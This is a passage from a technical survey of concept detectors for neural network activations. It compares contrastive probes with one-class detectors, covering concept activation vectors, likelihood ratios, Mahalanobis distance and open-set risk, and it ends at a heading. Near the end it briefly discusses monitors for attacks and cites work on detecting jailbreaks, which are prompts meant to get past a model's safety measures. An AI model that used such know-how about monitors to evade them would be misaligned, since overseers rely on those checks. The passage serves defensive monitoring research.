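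Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, found the same dependence in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Walker kept zero as the target and used each of the other digits in turn as the negatives. The direction from seven to zero resembled the direction from nine to zero but was quite different from the direction from six to zero. Walker built these vectors only from pairs of activations near the boundary between two digits. Ordinary CAVs for the same pairs of digits varied less.

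Schnoor and colleagues argue that earlier work largely overlooked this dependence, even though the choice of non-concept examples is rather arbitrary. They illustrate the danger with an attack that manipulates a CAV to raise or lower the TCAV sensitivities of chosen classes. This is a worst case, since an ordinary analyst has no reason to optimise a direction for misleading results. But an analyst who tries several negative sets and reports the most striking result could unintentionally produce similarly misleading results.

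### Random inputs, other concepts and matched pairs

A direction captures whatever differs on average between the positives and the negatives, so features equally present in both cancel out. Random photographs have little in common with photographs of striped fabric except that both are photographs, so the resulting direction may capture close-up views, cloth and the absence of a background as well as stripes. However, random negatives are easy to collect and cover varied inputs. An analyst can even use one broad average for every concept, as *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) does by subtracting a shared baseline from each concept's activation.

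Using other concepts as negatives removes more of the incidental differences. Kim and colleagues trained "relative" CAVs this way, for example with striped textures against dotted and meshed ones. All three sets are textures, so what they have in common largely cancels, and the direction mainly reflects the kind of pattern. *ConEx* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, likewise builds each concept's direction by subtracting the mean of examples of the other concepts. The drawback is that the comparison is narrower. A plain blue sky fits none of the three texture sets, just as the cat fits neither category of the fruit-and-vegetable classifier.

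Matched pairs are meant to differ only in the concept. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes contrastive activation addition, a common way to use such pairs with language models. For each pair of texts, an analyst subtracts the negative's activation at the last token from the positive's, then averages the differences. A related method uses the first principal component of the differences as the concept direction.

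The average of the pair differences equals the difference of the two class means, so any advantage of matching must come from the data. The members of each pair share a context, and subtracting one from the other removes the noise that context would otherwise add. Suppose a concept shifts activations by 4 units in a 4,096-dimensional space where everything else varies with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. With 100 unrelated positives and 100 unrelated negatives, the expected cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is about 0.40. With 100 pairs whose members are correlated at 0.9 in everything else, it is about 0.81.

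However, it is hard to write a pair that differs in only one way. Replacing "bomb" with "cake" in a request for instructions makes the request harmless, but it also changes the subject from weapons to baking. Pairs also cover only the contexts that someone thought to write. Close matching involves a trade-off for detectors in particular, because negatives that match the positives more closely are less like the range of inputs the detector will receive in use.

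Another choice is whether to label examples by the correct answers or by the language model's own. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) computes a difference-of-means direction for logical validity from arguments sorted by the model's answers, so an invalid argument that the model labelled valid counts as a positive. This suits a study of the model's internal judgements. A detector meant to catch invalid arguments would need the true labels, since otherwise it would be trained to reproduce the model's mistakes.

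### Variation between samples of negatives

Even for a given kind of negative, the direction depends on the particular sample. To measure this effect, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, held the concept examples fixed and repeatedly drew *N* random negatives, fitting a new CAV each time. They measured variability as the variance of each CAV entry across draws, summed over all entries.

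They prove that for logistic regression this variability shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* as *N* grows, under mild conditions on the activations, and they obtain similar results for SVMs and for the difference of means. Ten times as many negatives therefore give a tenth of the variance. In experiments with 10 to 300 negatives, the rule held approximately for images, tables and text, and for models that combine images with text. In their comparison on tabular data, difference of means had the lowest variability for a given computing time.

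A direction that hardly changes between samples may still be wrong. According to Schnoor and colleagues, the covariance of the difference of means is

*Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋*

where *n₊* and *n₋* are the numbers of positives and negatives. More negatives shrink only the second term. Suppose there are just 50 dogs, with cars as negatives, in the same 4,096-dimensional setting. The table shows expected cosine similarities when the analyst keeps the dogs and draws new cars.

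| Number of cars | Similarity between directions from two samples of cars | Similarity to the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

With 5,000 cars the direction is almost perfectly reproducible but far from the true one, because the same 50 dogs introduce the same error in every repetition. This matters when interpreting FastCAV's stability. Across networks, FastCAV directions trained with different random negatives had an average similarity of 0.60 to 0.83, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for SVMs. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain that only the overall mean changes between runs of FastCAV, whereas their SVM training adds further randomness. The comparison is good evidence that FastCAV is more repeatable, but not that its directions are closer to the concept.

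Drawing more negatives from a badly chosen pool also can't correct for the choice of pool. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the directions converge to a limit that depends on the distribution of the negatives, so a different pool generally has a different limit. They cite earlier work in which CAVs for the same concept from different datasets had low cosine similarity.

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of TCAV scores, unlike that of the directions themselves, often stopped falling as *N* grew. They explain that the score counts only whether each image's sensitivity is positive or negative, so a sensitivity near zero can change sign after the slightest change in direction. Averaging over independent runs reduces this variance in proportion to the number of runs. They therefore recommend one large sample of negatives for a stable direction, which is what a detector needs, and many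 modest samples for a stable TCAV score.

### Filters and patterns

So far, a concept direction has served both to separate positives from negatives and to describe how an activation changes when the concept is present. The best direction for one purpose can be a poor choice for the other. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned about this in brain research, where a surgeon might mistake a classifier's largest weights for the brain areas involved in some function. They distinguish a filter, a set of weights for extracting a signal, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data.

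Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first contains the signal plus a strong disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in the first channel. The second channel has a large weight in the filter only because it helps cancel the disturbance.

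Another of their examples shows how much a filter can gain. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the classes differ only in the first channel. Within each class, the channel variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30, so when noise pushes the first channel up, the second tends to go down.

| Direction | Gap between means | Standard deviation within a class | Gap in standard deviations |
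|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the difference of means | 3 | 1.01 | 2.97 |
| (0, 1), the second channel alone | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| (1, 2), the LDA direction | 3 | 0.65 | 4.63 |

LDA gives the second channel twice the weight of the informative one. The second channel adds nothing to the gap between the class means, but it cancels much of the noise.

The filter is easy to convert back into the pattern. LDA's weights are *Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)*, so multiplying them by Σ returns the difference of means. In this example, Σ times (1, 2) is (0.42, 0), which points along the first channel only. For other linear filters, the conversion multiplies the weights by the covariance of all the data and divides by the variance of the extracted signal. Neuroscientists still use this conversion. For instance, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain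 activity before comparing regions.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to CAVs. They fit their Pattern-CAV by predicting each entry of the activation from the concept label, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the label from the activation. When the label is binary, the result is again the difference of means.

Rescaling a coordinate can also turn a filter's weights away from the concept's true effect, or pattern. Suppose the concept adds equally to two coordinates, so its pattern is (1, 1), and the best filter also has weights (1, 1). If the network's values for the first coordinate become ten times larger, the pattern becomes (10, 1), while the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression become (0.1, 1). The classifier makes the same decisions as before, but the angle between its weights and the pattern has grown from 0 to about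 79 degrees.

Pahde and colleagues tested directions against a known answer by using images that differed only in the concept. In one experiment they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and took the change in each activation as the true concept direction. They did similar experiments with brightened X-rays of hands and with synthetic birds whose parts they could alter. In all three datasets and at every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, the Pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the weights of an SVM. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

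They then retrained each network to stop relying on an artefact by penalising its sensitivity along the artefact's direction. In VGG16, the share of the network's decision that an attribution method assigned to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the Pattern-CAV, but only to between 54% and 60% with four kinds of filter. The benefit was less clear on ResNet-18, where the share fell from 30% to 28%. Accuracy there rose from 54% to 73% on images with timestamps but fell from 84% to 76% on images without them.

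A filter is usually the right choice for a detector, whose job is to separate inputs that contain the concept from those that don't. Pahde and colleagues make the same point about applications that only need to determine whether a concept is present. A pattern is the right choice for explaining what a concept does to an activation, or for adding or removing the concept. However, a pattern leaves out only disturbances that are unrelated to the label, so if every dog in the training images stood on grass, the pattern for "dog" would include the grass. A filter relies on the noise in new inputs resembling the noise in training. If the covariance in Haufe's second example changed from −0.30 to +0.30, the LDA direction would amplify the noise instead of cancelling it, and the gap would shrink from 4.63 standard deviations to 1.79, well below the 2.97 for the simple difference of means.

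Estimating a good filter also takes data, which may be why the SVMs of Schmalwasser and colleagues were slightly less accurate than FastCAV on all but one of the networks where they compared the two. With 60 examples on each side, there is little evidence about which noise to cancel. The two methods found similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.81 and 0.90.

### Concepts without a single direction

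Sometimes neither a filter nor a pattern can represent the concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network has to separate the four species, but it need not put the two striped species on the same side of a flat boundary. Suppose zebras centre on (2, 2), tigers on (−2, −2), lions on (−2, 2) and cows on (2, −2). The striped animals and the unstriped animals both have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction. A straight line can put at most three of the four species on the correct side.

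A concept activation region replaces the line with a boundary that can curve or enclose several clusters. Crabbé and van der Schaar start from a kernel function, which is larger the closer two activations are. The concept density at *x* is the average kernel value between *x* and the positives, minus the average between *x* and the negatives. With a Gaussian kernel of width *s* = 2 and one example at each species' centre, the density is 0.48 for zebras and tigers and −0.48 for lions and cows. To avoid comparing every new activation with every example, they fit a support vector machine, which uses the same kind of kernel but needs only some of the examples.

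Like many one-class detectors, this detector uses closeness to known examples, but its boundary also depends on the negatives. Far from all the examples, both averages approach zero and provide almost no evidence either way. If the threshold is zero, a tiny difference between them decides whether the detector fires. A threshold clearly above zero would make it reject such inputs.

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained these detectors with 200 positives and 200 negatives per concept, on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. The regions were substantially more accurate than linear CAVs on new examples, especially in the deeper layers. The researchers point out that those layers have fewer dimensions, which makes it harder for a flat boundary to separate the examples. However, a linear kernel was enough in a network trained on records of prostate cancer patients, where it detected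 five grades of tumour with accuracies of 90% to 100%.

On the three datasets, the share of each class that falls inside a concept's region had a correlation of 0.86 to 1.00 with the share that shows the concept according to human annotations. For TCAV scores, the correlation was 0.52 to 0.74. This is good evidence that the regions detect concepts accurately, but it is a less fair test of TCAV. A TCAV score measures whether moving along the concept direction raises the output for a class, and a network can represent a bird's wing colour without using it to identify the species.

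The extra flexibility requires more computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the time to fit a region grows with the square of the number of random examples, while the time to fit a linear CAV grows in proportion to that number. A region also provides no single vector to add to an activation, so it is more useful for detecting a concept than for changing how strongly it is present.

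## How the two kinds are related mathematically

One-class and contrastive detectors can both be written as versions of a single formula. A contrastive detector compares its target class with an alternative, and the formula includes an alternative for the one-class detector too, even though that detector appears to have none.

### The likelihood ratio

Let *p₊(x)* be the probability density of an activation *x* within the target class, and *p₋(x)* its density among the things that the detector should reject. The likelihood ratio is

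*L(x) = p₊(x) / p₋(x)*

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, accepting every activation whose ratio exceeds a threshold gives the highest possible recall at the resulting false positive rate. Suppose activation space is divided into small cells, and a detector accepts or rejects each one. Accepting a cell that holds 2% of all dogs and 0.1% of everything else adds 2 points to recall and 0.1 points to the false positive rate. A cell with 5% of dogs and 1% of everything else adds more recall, but also four times as many false positives per dog. The detector therefore gets the most recall within a false positive limit by accepting the cells with the highest ratios first and stopping when it reaches the limit.

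A classifier trained on both classes also estimates the likelihood ratio *L*. If a share π of its training examples are positive, the probability that *x* is positive is *πL/(πL + 1 − π)*. This probability rises with *L*, so it ranks activations in the same order as *L*. Logistic regression also assumes that log *L* is a linear function of *x*.

The lemma guarantees the best result only against the alternative in the formula. In the toy example, the dog-versus-car probe is the optimal detector of dogs among cars, but it still accepts horses.

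### Two limits of one formula

If both classes are Gaussian, the logarithm of the ratio is

*log L(x) = ½ d₋(x)² − ½ d₊(x)² + constant*

Here *d₊* and *d₋* are the Mahalanobis distances from the target class and from the alternative, each computed with that class's own mean and covariance. The constant doesn't depend on *x*, so it only shifts the threshold.

Suppose first that both classes have the same covariance Σ. Expanding either squared distance produces the quadratic term *xᵀΣ⁻¹x*, and the two copies cancel. What remains is linear:

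*log L(x) = (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant*

This is a linear probe with LDA's weights.

Suppose instead that the alternative has standard deviation *s* in every direction. As *s* grows, its squared distance, *‖x − μ₋‖²/s²*, approaches zero at every fixed *x*, so only *−½ d₊(x)²* still varies with *x*. This term is the score of a one-class detector based on Mahalanobis distance.

The toy example shows the steps in between. The alternative is centred on the cars, and its spread *s* starts at 1, the same as the dogs' spread. The table gives log *L* at several points, minus its value at the dogs' centre, (4, 0).

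| Spread *s* of the alternative | Cars (0, 0) | Horses (4, 4) | New kind of dog (4, −4) | A distant point (12, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear probe) | −16 | 0 | 0 | +32 |
| 2 | −10 | −6 | −6 | −16 |
| 5 | −8.3 | −7.7 | −7.7 | −29.4 |
| Infinite (one-class) | −8 | −8 | −8 | −32 |

In the first row, only the position along the line from cars to dogs matters. In the last row, only the distance from the dogs matters. The change is gradual for cars and horses. It is more abrupt for the distant point because the accepted region becomes bounded as soon as *s* exceeds 1. The boundary may still be far away. For example, with *s* = 1.1 and 95% recall, the detector accepts activations on the first axis from about 2.3 to about 44.

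An anomaly monitor is the second limit with the roles of the two classes swapped. Normal behaviour is the narrow class and anomalies are the very broad one, so the monitor fires wherever the density of normal behaviour is low.

### Density levels as classification

The broad Gaussian is one example of a more general result. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel proved in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005) that finding the region where a class is dense is equivalent to separating the class from a reference distribution.

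Let *r(x)* be the density of the reference. The task is to find the activations for which *p₊(x)/r(x)* exceeds some level *t*. Build a training set in which a share 1/(1 + *t*) of the examples come from the target class and the rest come from the reference, labelled as negatives. The probability that an example at *x* is positive is then

*p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + t·r(x))*

This exceeds one half exactly when *p₊(x)/r(x)* exceeds *t*, so the ideal classifier's boundary is the boundary of the dense region. For *t* = 3, a quarter of the examples would come from the class and three quarters from the reference. Steinwart and colleagues also proved that the equivalence holds for imperfectly trained classifiers in the following sense: as a classifier's error approaches the lowest possible value, the region it accepts approaches the dense region, and vice versa.

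If the reference is uniform, *r(x)* is the same everywhere and the dense region depends only on *p₊*. Fitting a Gaussian to the dogs and accepting everything above a density threshold therefore amounts to contrasting dogs with uniform noise. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly assume a uniform reference. An analyst who uses one of these methods chooses the threshold but may not notice the assumption.

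The theorem also justifies Tax and Duin's artificial outliers, as long as the analyst draws them from the intended reference and weights them correctly. Steinwart and colleagues built an SVM this way and tested it on 16 months of network traffic from one computer. They described each hour by 12 features and used a uniform reference. Their measure of error combined the share of real traffic that a detector rejected with the share of the reference that it accepted. The new SVM and a mixture of Gaussians did much better than a one-class SVM and a single Gaussian at nearly every level. However, they acknowledge that the measure may penalise the one-class SVM, which doesn't use a reference.

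A detector with a low error of this kind finds the dense region almost perfectly, but it can still miss most intrusions if they are not spread uniformly. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) make the same point about images in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They prove that ranking images by density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier trained against uniform noise, and they see little reason to expect such a classifier to provide much information about other kinds of photograph.

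### The effect of coordinates

"Uniform" has no fixed meaning, because a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates generally isn't uniform in another. Suppose a single number *x* has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among dogs, and an analyst records *y = eˣ* instead. No information is lost, since *x* is the logarithm of *y*. But the change of coordinates stretches some parts of the line and squeezes others, and the density has to adjust:

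*density of y = p(x) / eˣ*

The probability density for a dog at *x* = −2 is 7.4 times lower than for a dog at *x* = 0 when measured in *x*, but the two densities are equal when measured in *y*. A threshold on density could therefore reject the first dog in one coordinate system and accept it in the other.

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Changing coordinates divides *p₊* and *p₋* by the same factor at each point, so the factor cancels in the ratio. A linear change also preserves the ranking of activations by a single density, because the factor is then the same everywhere.

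Particle physicists meet this problem when they search collisions for signs of unknown particles. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, illustrated it with background events from a Gaussian with mean 0 and signal events from one with mean 1. An autoencoder and a density model, both trained only on background, detected the signal reasonably well. After a change of coordinates that made the background uniform, both failed. After another change, both ranked the signal as more normal than the background. A classifier trained to separate pure background from a sample containing 10% signal performed equally well in all three coordinate systems. Kasieczka and colleagues deliberately chose extreme changes, and found smaller but still noticeable effects with realistic collider data.

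No amount of training data removes the dependence. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that an invertible change of coordinates can give the points of a distribution almost any density values. Someone who knew the density perfectly could therefore still get almost any ranking of normal and anomalous points by choosing the coordinates. Such an extreme choice is unlikely in practice, but a network's layers apply nonlinear functions, so the choice of layer partly determines what a one-class detector contrasts its class with.

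Real probes are less robust than the ideal ratio. A linear probe can learn only flat boundaries, and a boundary that is flat at one layer may be curved at another. Probes therefore depend on coordinates too, but labelled examples of both classes can reveal this dependence.

### Positives and an unlabelled background

An analyst who distrusts uniform noise but has no labelled negatives can use a background set, a broad sample of ordinary activations. The background will usually contain some examples of the target class. If their share is π, its density is *p₀ = πp₊ + (1 − π)p₋*, and the ratio of the target class to the background is

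*p₊(x) / p₀(x) = L(x) / (πL(x) + 1 − π)*

This also rises with *L*, so hidden dogs in the background don't change the ideal ranking, but they compress the top of the scale. With 10% dogs in the background, activations with likelihood ratios of 10 and 1,000 score 5.3 and 9.9, and no score can exceed 10.

Learning from such data has the name positive-unlabelled learning. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to recover probabilities as well as a ranking. They assume that every positive has the same chance *c* of carrying a label, whatever its other features. An ordinary classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled examples then estimates

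*g(x) = c × (probability that x is positive)*

Dividing *g* by *c* gives the desired probability. If one dog in five carries a label, an unmistakable dog gets a *g* of only 0.2, so the threshold for "more likely a dog than not" is 0.1 instead of 0.5. The average of *g* over held-out labelled positives estimates *c*. In a simulation where *c* was 0.2, Elkan and Noto obtained an estimate of 0.193 from 20 such examples.

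Elkan and Noto then applied the method to a database of proteins involved in carrying signals across cell membranes. Its curators had 2,453 positive records but no list of proteins that didn't belong. Elkan and Noto used 4,906 records from a general protein database as the unlabelled set, of which 348 turned out to be positives. Their methods did better than the best previous one, a specially weighted SVM.

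Two conditions limit the use of this result for concept detectors. Estimating *c* requires labelled and unlabelled examples from a single sample, but an analyst usually collects dog photographs separately from the background. The ranking is then still valid, but the data no longer determine how common dogs are, so they can't provide the correct probabilities. The labelled dogs must also be typical. If they include no greyhounds but the background does, training pushes greyhounds towards the negative side. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses this kind of bias, which earlier methods handled either by estimating each positive's chance of being labelled or by making restrictive assumptions.

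A monitor can use the same idea with normal behaviour as the labelled class. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) reduces the problem to classifying normal examples against an unlabelled sample that may contain anomalies, with a false positive rate chosen in advance. An earlier paper by Scott and Blanchard, *Novelty Detection*, states that detectors trained this way approach the optimum whatever the distribution of the anomalies, unlike detectors that only look for low density. However, the unlabelled sample must contain the relevant anomalies, and it cannot include a kind of attack that first appears after training.

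### Relative Mahalanobis distance

A background can also enter the formula without any classifier. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one Gaussian to each known class and another to all the training data together, ignoring the labels. Their relative Mahalanobis distance is

*d₊(x)² − d₀(x)²*

where *d₀* is the distance from the background. Apart from constants, this is −2 times the log likelihood ratio of the class to the background. In directions where the class and the background have the same distribution, the two terms cancel.

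That cancellation removes much of the irrelevant variation that limited the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance to 0.55 in the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions. Suppose the background matches the dogs in 4,095 of those dimensions. In the remaining dimension, where horses differ from dogs, the background has the same mean as the dogs but three times the standard deviation. If every mean and covariance is known exactly, relative distance has an AUROC of 0.995. This works even if the background contains no horses, as long as it varies more than dogs do in the direction where horses differ.

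Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and tested on CIFAR-10, which has different categories. The CIFAR-10 photographs were unusually far from the known classes in the 120 directions of greatest variance. In the remaining directions they were no farther away than CIFAR-100 photographs, but those directions still contributed much of the total distance. Subtracting the background distance nearly eliminated the contribution of those remaining directions and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

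The gain from relative distance tends to be smaller when the features already suit the task. On CLINC, a test of whether a system recognises user requests outside its known range, relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 with activations from BERT, a general-purpose language model. After Ren and colleagues trained BERT further to classify the known requests, plain distance reached 0.979 and relative distance 0.976. They suggest that the extra training removes features that don't distinguish the classes. On a genomics benchmark, however, relative distance still raised the AUROC from 0.559 to 0.720 after the extra training. Concept detectors are usually applied to networks that haven't been trained for the concept in question, so the results without extra training are more relevant to them.

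The background must also be estimated. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cautions that the method's statistical assumptions often fit other datasets poorly, and that the method is less effective in high dimensions, where correlations between features are hard to estimate.

### Mean-centring and shared-background discriminants

If the target class and the background share a covariance, the quadratic terms cancel as before and the result is a linear probe with the background as its negatives. The simplest version assumes that this covariance is round, which leaves only a difference of means:

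*w = μ₊ − μ₀*

In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) use this direction to steer language models. They observe that a model's activations share a large offset from the origin, so the mean of any set of activations consists largely of that offset. Subtracting the average activation over ordinary text removes the offset, so an analyst who wants a direction for fantasy stories doesn't have to decide what the opposite of fantasy is.

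They demonstrated the effect by listing the words that each direction most strongly promoted in the language model GPT-2 XL. Without centring, the top five words for fantasy, science fiction and sport were identical and included "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", and the sport list included "victorious". In another experiment, they steered GPT-J-6B to perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At one middle layer, centring raised the average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, but it didn't help at every layer. These experiments test steering, which requires a pattern, so they don't show that the same direction is the best filter for detection.

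The filter also needs the covariance. Hariharan, Malik and Ramanan (2012), in *Discriminative Decorrelation for Clustering and Classification*, trained object detectors with

*w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₀)*

They estimated *μ₀* and Σ once, from unlabelled patches of 10,000 photographs, and reused them for every kind of object, so only *μ₊* was specific to the object. Their inputs were summaries of the edges in each patch, since the work predates the widespread use of neural networks for images.

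For pedestrians, this detector had an average precision of 75.1%, compared with 79.7% for an SVM trained on large numbers of negatives. Average precision is the share of flagged patches that are correct, averaged over levels of recall. Without Σ⁻¹, average precision fell below 10%. LDA did worse than a difference of means in the tests of Schmalwasser and colleagues. But they had only 120 examples, whereas Hariharan and colleagues could estimate the covariance from an almost unlimited supply of unlabelled patches.

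If positives and negatives have the same covariance, mixing any share of positives into the background changes the length of *w* but not its direction. The added positives move *μ₀* towards *μ₊* and stretch Σ along the line between the two means, and both changes only rescale *w*.

Desai, Eledath and colleagues (2015), in *De-Correlating CNN Features for Generative Classification*, repeated the approach with neural network activations and 397 scene categories. Their detectors were almost as accurate as SVMs trained with explicit negatives. Accuracy fell as they gradually made Σ more spherical, so the covariance was useful for activations too. They estimated the background from the entire image collection, including the test images but not their labels, and a background estimated from other images might fit less well.

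### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Ideal density-based one-class and contrastive detectors differ only in how broad an alternative they assume. Some one-class methods fit this description only loosely. Reconstruction error, for example, does not depend on how far an activation lies along the fitted surface.

The claim is much weaker for detectors trained on limited data. Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that their equivalences describe optimal classifiers, and that real classifiers may approach the optimum arbitrarily slowly. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a classifier can reject nearly all uniform noise without learning to distinguish dogs from horses. A Gaussian fitted to dogs has the same ideal target as that classifier, but makes different errors before reaching it.

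An analyst can inspect and extend negatives and background sets, but the implicit reference of a one-class detector is an assumption that can't be tested with held-out examples of dogs. Steinwart and colleagues distinguish two cases. If "anomalous" means "rare compared with the chosen reference", the choice is part of the definition and can't be wrong. If each input has a true but hidden label, a poor reference causes errors that more data from the same source can't remove. Concept detectors belong to the second case, because whether a horse is a dog doesn't depend on the choice of reference.

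The table sets out the practical differences.

| Detector | Alternative to the target class | Data needed besides positives | Remedy if the alternative is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Uniform in the chosen coordinates | None | Change the coordinates or the method |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | A Gaussian fitted to the background | Unlabelled background | Refit the background Gaussian |
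| Mean-centring or shared-background discriminant | The background, with the target's covariance | Unlabelled background | Recompute the background and every direction |
| Positive-unlabelled classifier | The background itself | Unlabelled background | Collect a new background and retrain |
| Contrastive probe | The chosen negatives | Labelled negatives for the concept | Add negatives and retrain that probe |

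Training on positives alone is an advantage only if the positives are clean. A monitor's "positives" are ordinary traffic, which may already contain attacks, and *Anomaly Detection with Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Risk Estimators* says the usual assumption that such data contains no attacks is impractical. If examples of attacks are available, a detector can explicitly fit the distributions of both ordinary traffic and attacks. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, subtracting Mahalanobis distances to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety measures.

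Analysts can also use a background set to check false positives. Suppose a dog detector flags 3% of the background. If it flags dogs at least as often as other things, its false positive rate on inputs like the background is at most 3%. An analyst who also knows that 1% of the background are dogs and that recall is 95% can calculate a rate of about 2.1%. This check also works for one-class detectors, without changing how they are fitted.

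Adding a concept to a set of shared-background discriminants requires only one new mean. But because the detectors all use the same *μ₀* and Σ, updating these when ordinary inputs change alters every direction, and the analyst must recheck every threshold. Retraining one contrastive probe with new negatives leaves the others unchanged.

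## Inputs from classes absent from training

Two classes in the toy example are absent from training. A dog detector should reject the horses, centred on (4, 4), and accept a new kind of dog, centred on (4, −4). We can calculate exactly how a detector trained on the known dogs at (4, 0), with or without the cars at (0, 0) as negatives, responds to each.

### Horses and new dogs

The contrastive detector's boundary is the vertical line halfway between cars and dogs, so the detector accepts any activation whose first coordinate exceeds 2. For horses, that coordinate has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The boundary is 2 standard deviations below that mean, so the detector accepts 97.7% of horses. The second coordinate has no effect, so the detector accepts the same percentage of new dogs.

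The one-class detector with 95% recall accepts activations within 2.45 units of (4, 0), because a known dog lies farther away than *r* with probability exp(−*r*²/2), which is 5% at *r* = 2.45. The horses' centre is 4 units from (4, 0), so a horse's squared distance from that point follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 4² = 16. The detector therefore accepts 4.3% of horses. It also accepts 4.3% of the new dogs, whose centre is equally far away.

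| Share accepted | Known dogs | Cars | Horses | New dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive detector | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| One-class detector | 95.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The contrastive detector is wrong about nearly all the horses, and the one-class detector is wrong about nearly all the new dogs.

A better training method cannot fix this. Suppose the two unseen clouds swapped places, with the horses below and the new dogs above. The training data would be the same, and so would any detector trained on them. If the detector accepts a share *a* of the upper cloud and *b* of the lower one, its accuracy on an equal mix of the two is (1 − *a* + *b*)/2 before the swap and (1 + *a* − *b*)/2 after it. These average to one half for any *a* and *b*.

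The training data can't distinguish a new kind of dog from a different animal, so each method relies on an assumption. The contrastive detector relies on the assumption that only the difference between dogs and cars matters, and the one-class detector on the assumption that any sufficiently large difference from the known dogs matters. Which assumption is better depends on what else the detector will encounter and how bad each kind of error is. If a share *q* of unseen inputs are dogs, and a miss is *c* times as bad as a false positive, the contrastive detector does better on unseen inputs when *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally bad, this threshold is one half, which favours the one-class detector for most concepts, since most unfamiliar things are not examples of a given concept. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%.

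### The case against contrastive detectors

Many researchers draw a more general conclusion from examples like the horses, namely that contrastive detectors are unsuitable wherever unseen classes are likely. The argument has four premises:

1. A linear detector accepts a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, however far away.
2. Training determines the position of the boundary only near the examples.
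3. The detector's confidence does not fall with distance from the examples, so a stricter threshold doesn't help.
4. Inputs from unseen classes often land in the accepted region.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues made the argument for image recognition in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), using a linear support vector machine that separates dogs from birds and frogs as an example. It also labels a raccoon "dog" because nothing limits how far that label extends. They also note that one more training example can move the boundary a great deal far from the data. In the toy example, tilting the boundary by 10 degrees around (2, 0) moves it 0.7 units sideways at the height of the horses but 7 units at ten times that height.

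Their measure of the problem is open space risk. Open space is the part of activation space far from the known examples, and the risk of a detector is the share of its accepted volume that lies there:

*R(f) = (accepted volume in open space) / (total accepted volume)*

To compute open space risk, Scheirer and colleagues enclose the training data in a ball of radius *r* and count everything between it and a larger ball of radius *R* as open space. For a half-space in *d* dimensions, the risk is roughly 1 − (*r*/*R*)^*d*, which approaches 1 as *R* grows. With *R* = 2*r*, it is 0.75 in two dimensions and 0.999999 in twenty.

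In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a ReLU network's confidence in one class approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. A ReLU network, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, divides its input space into a finite number of flat-sided pieces. Within each piece, every class score is a linear function of the input. A straight line from the origin eventually enters one last piece and stays there. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and confidence rises with it. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any piece.

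In the toy example, a linear probe trained by logistic regression assigns the horses' centre a 99.97% probability of being a dog, the same probability it assigns to the known dogs' centre. Any threshold that rejected most horses would also reject most known dogs.

### Where that case is weak

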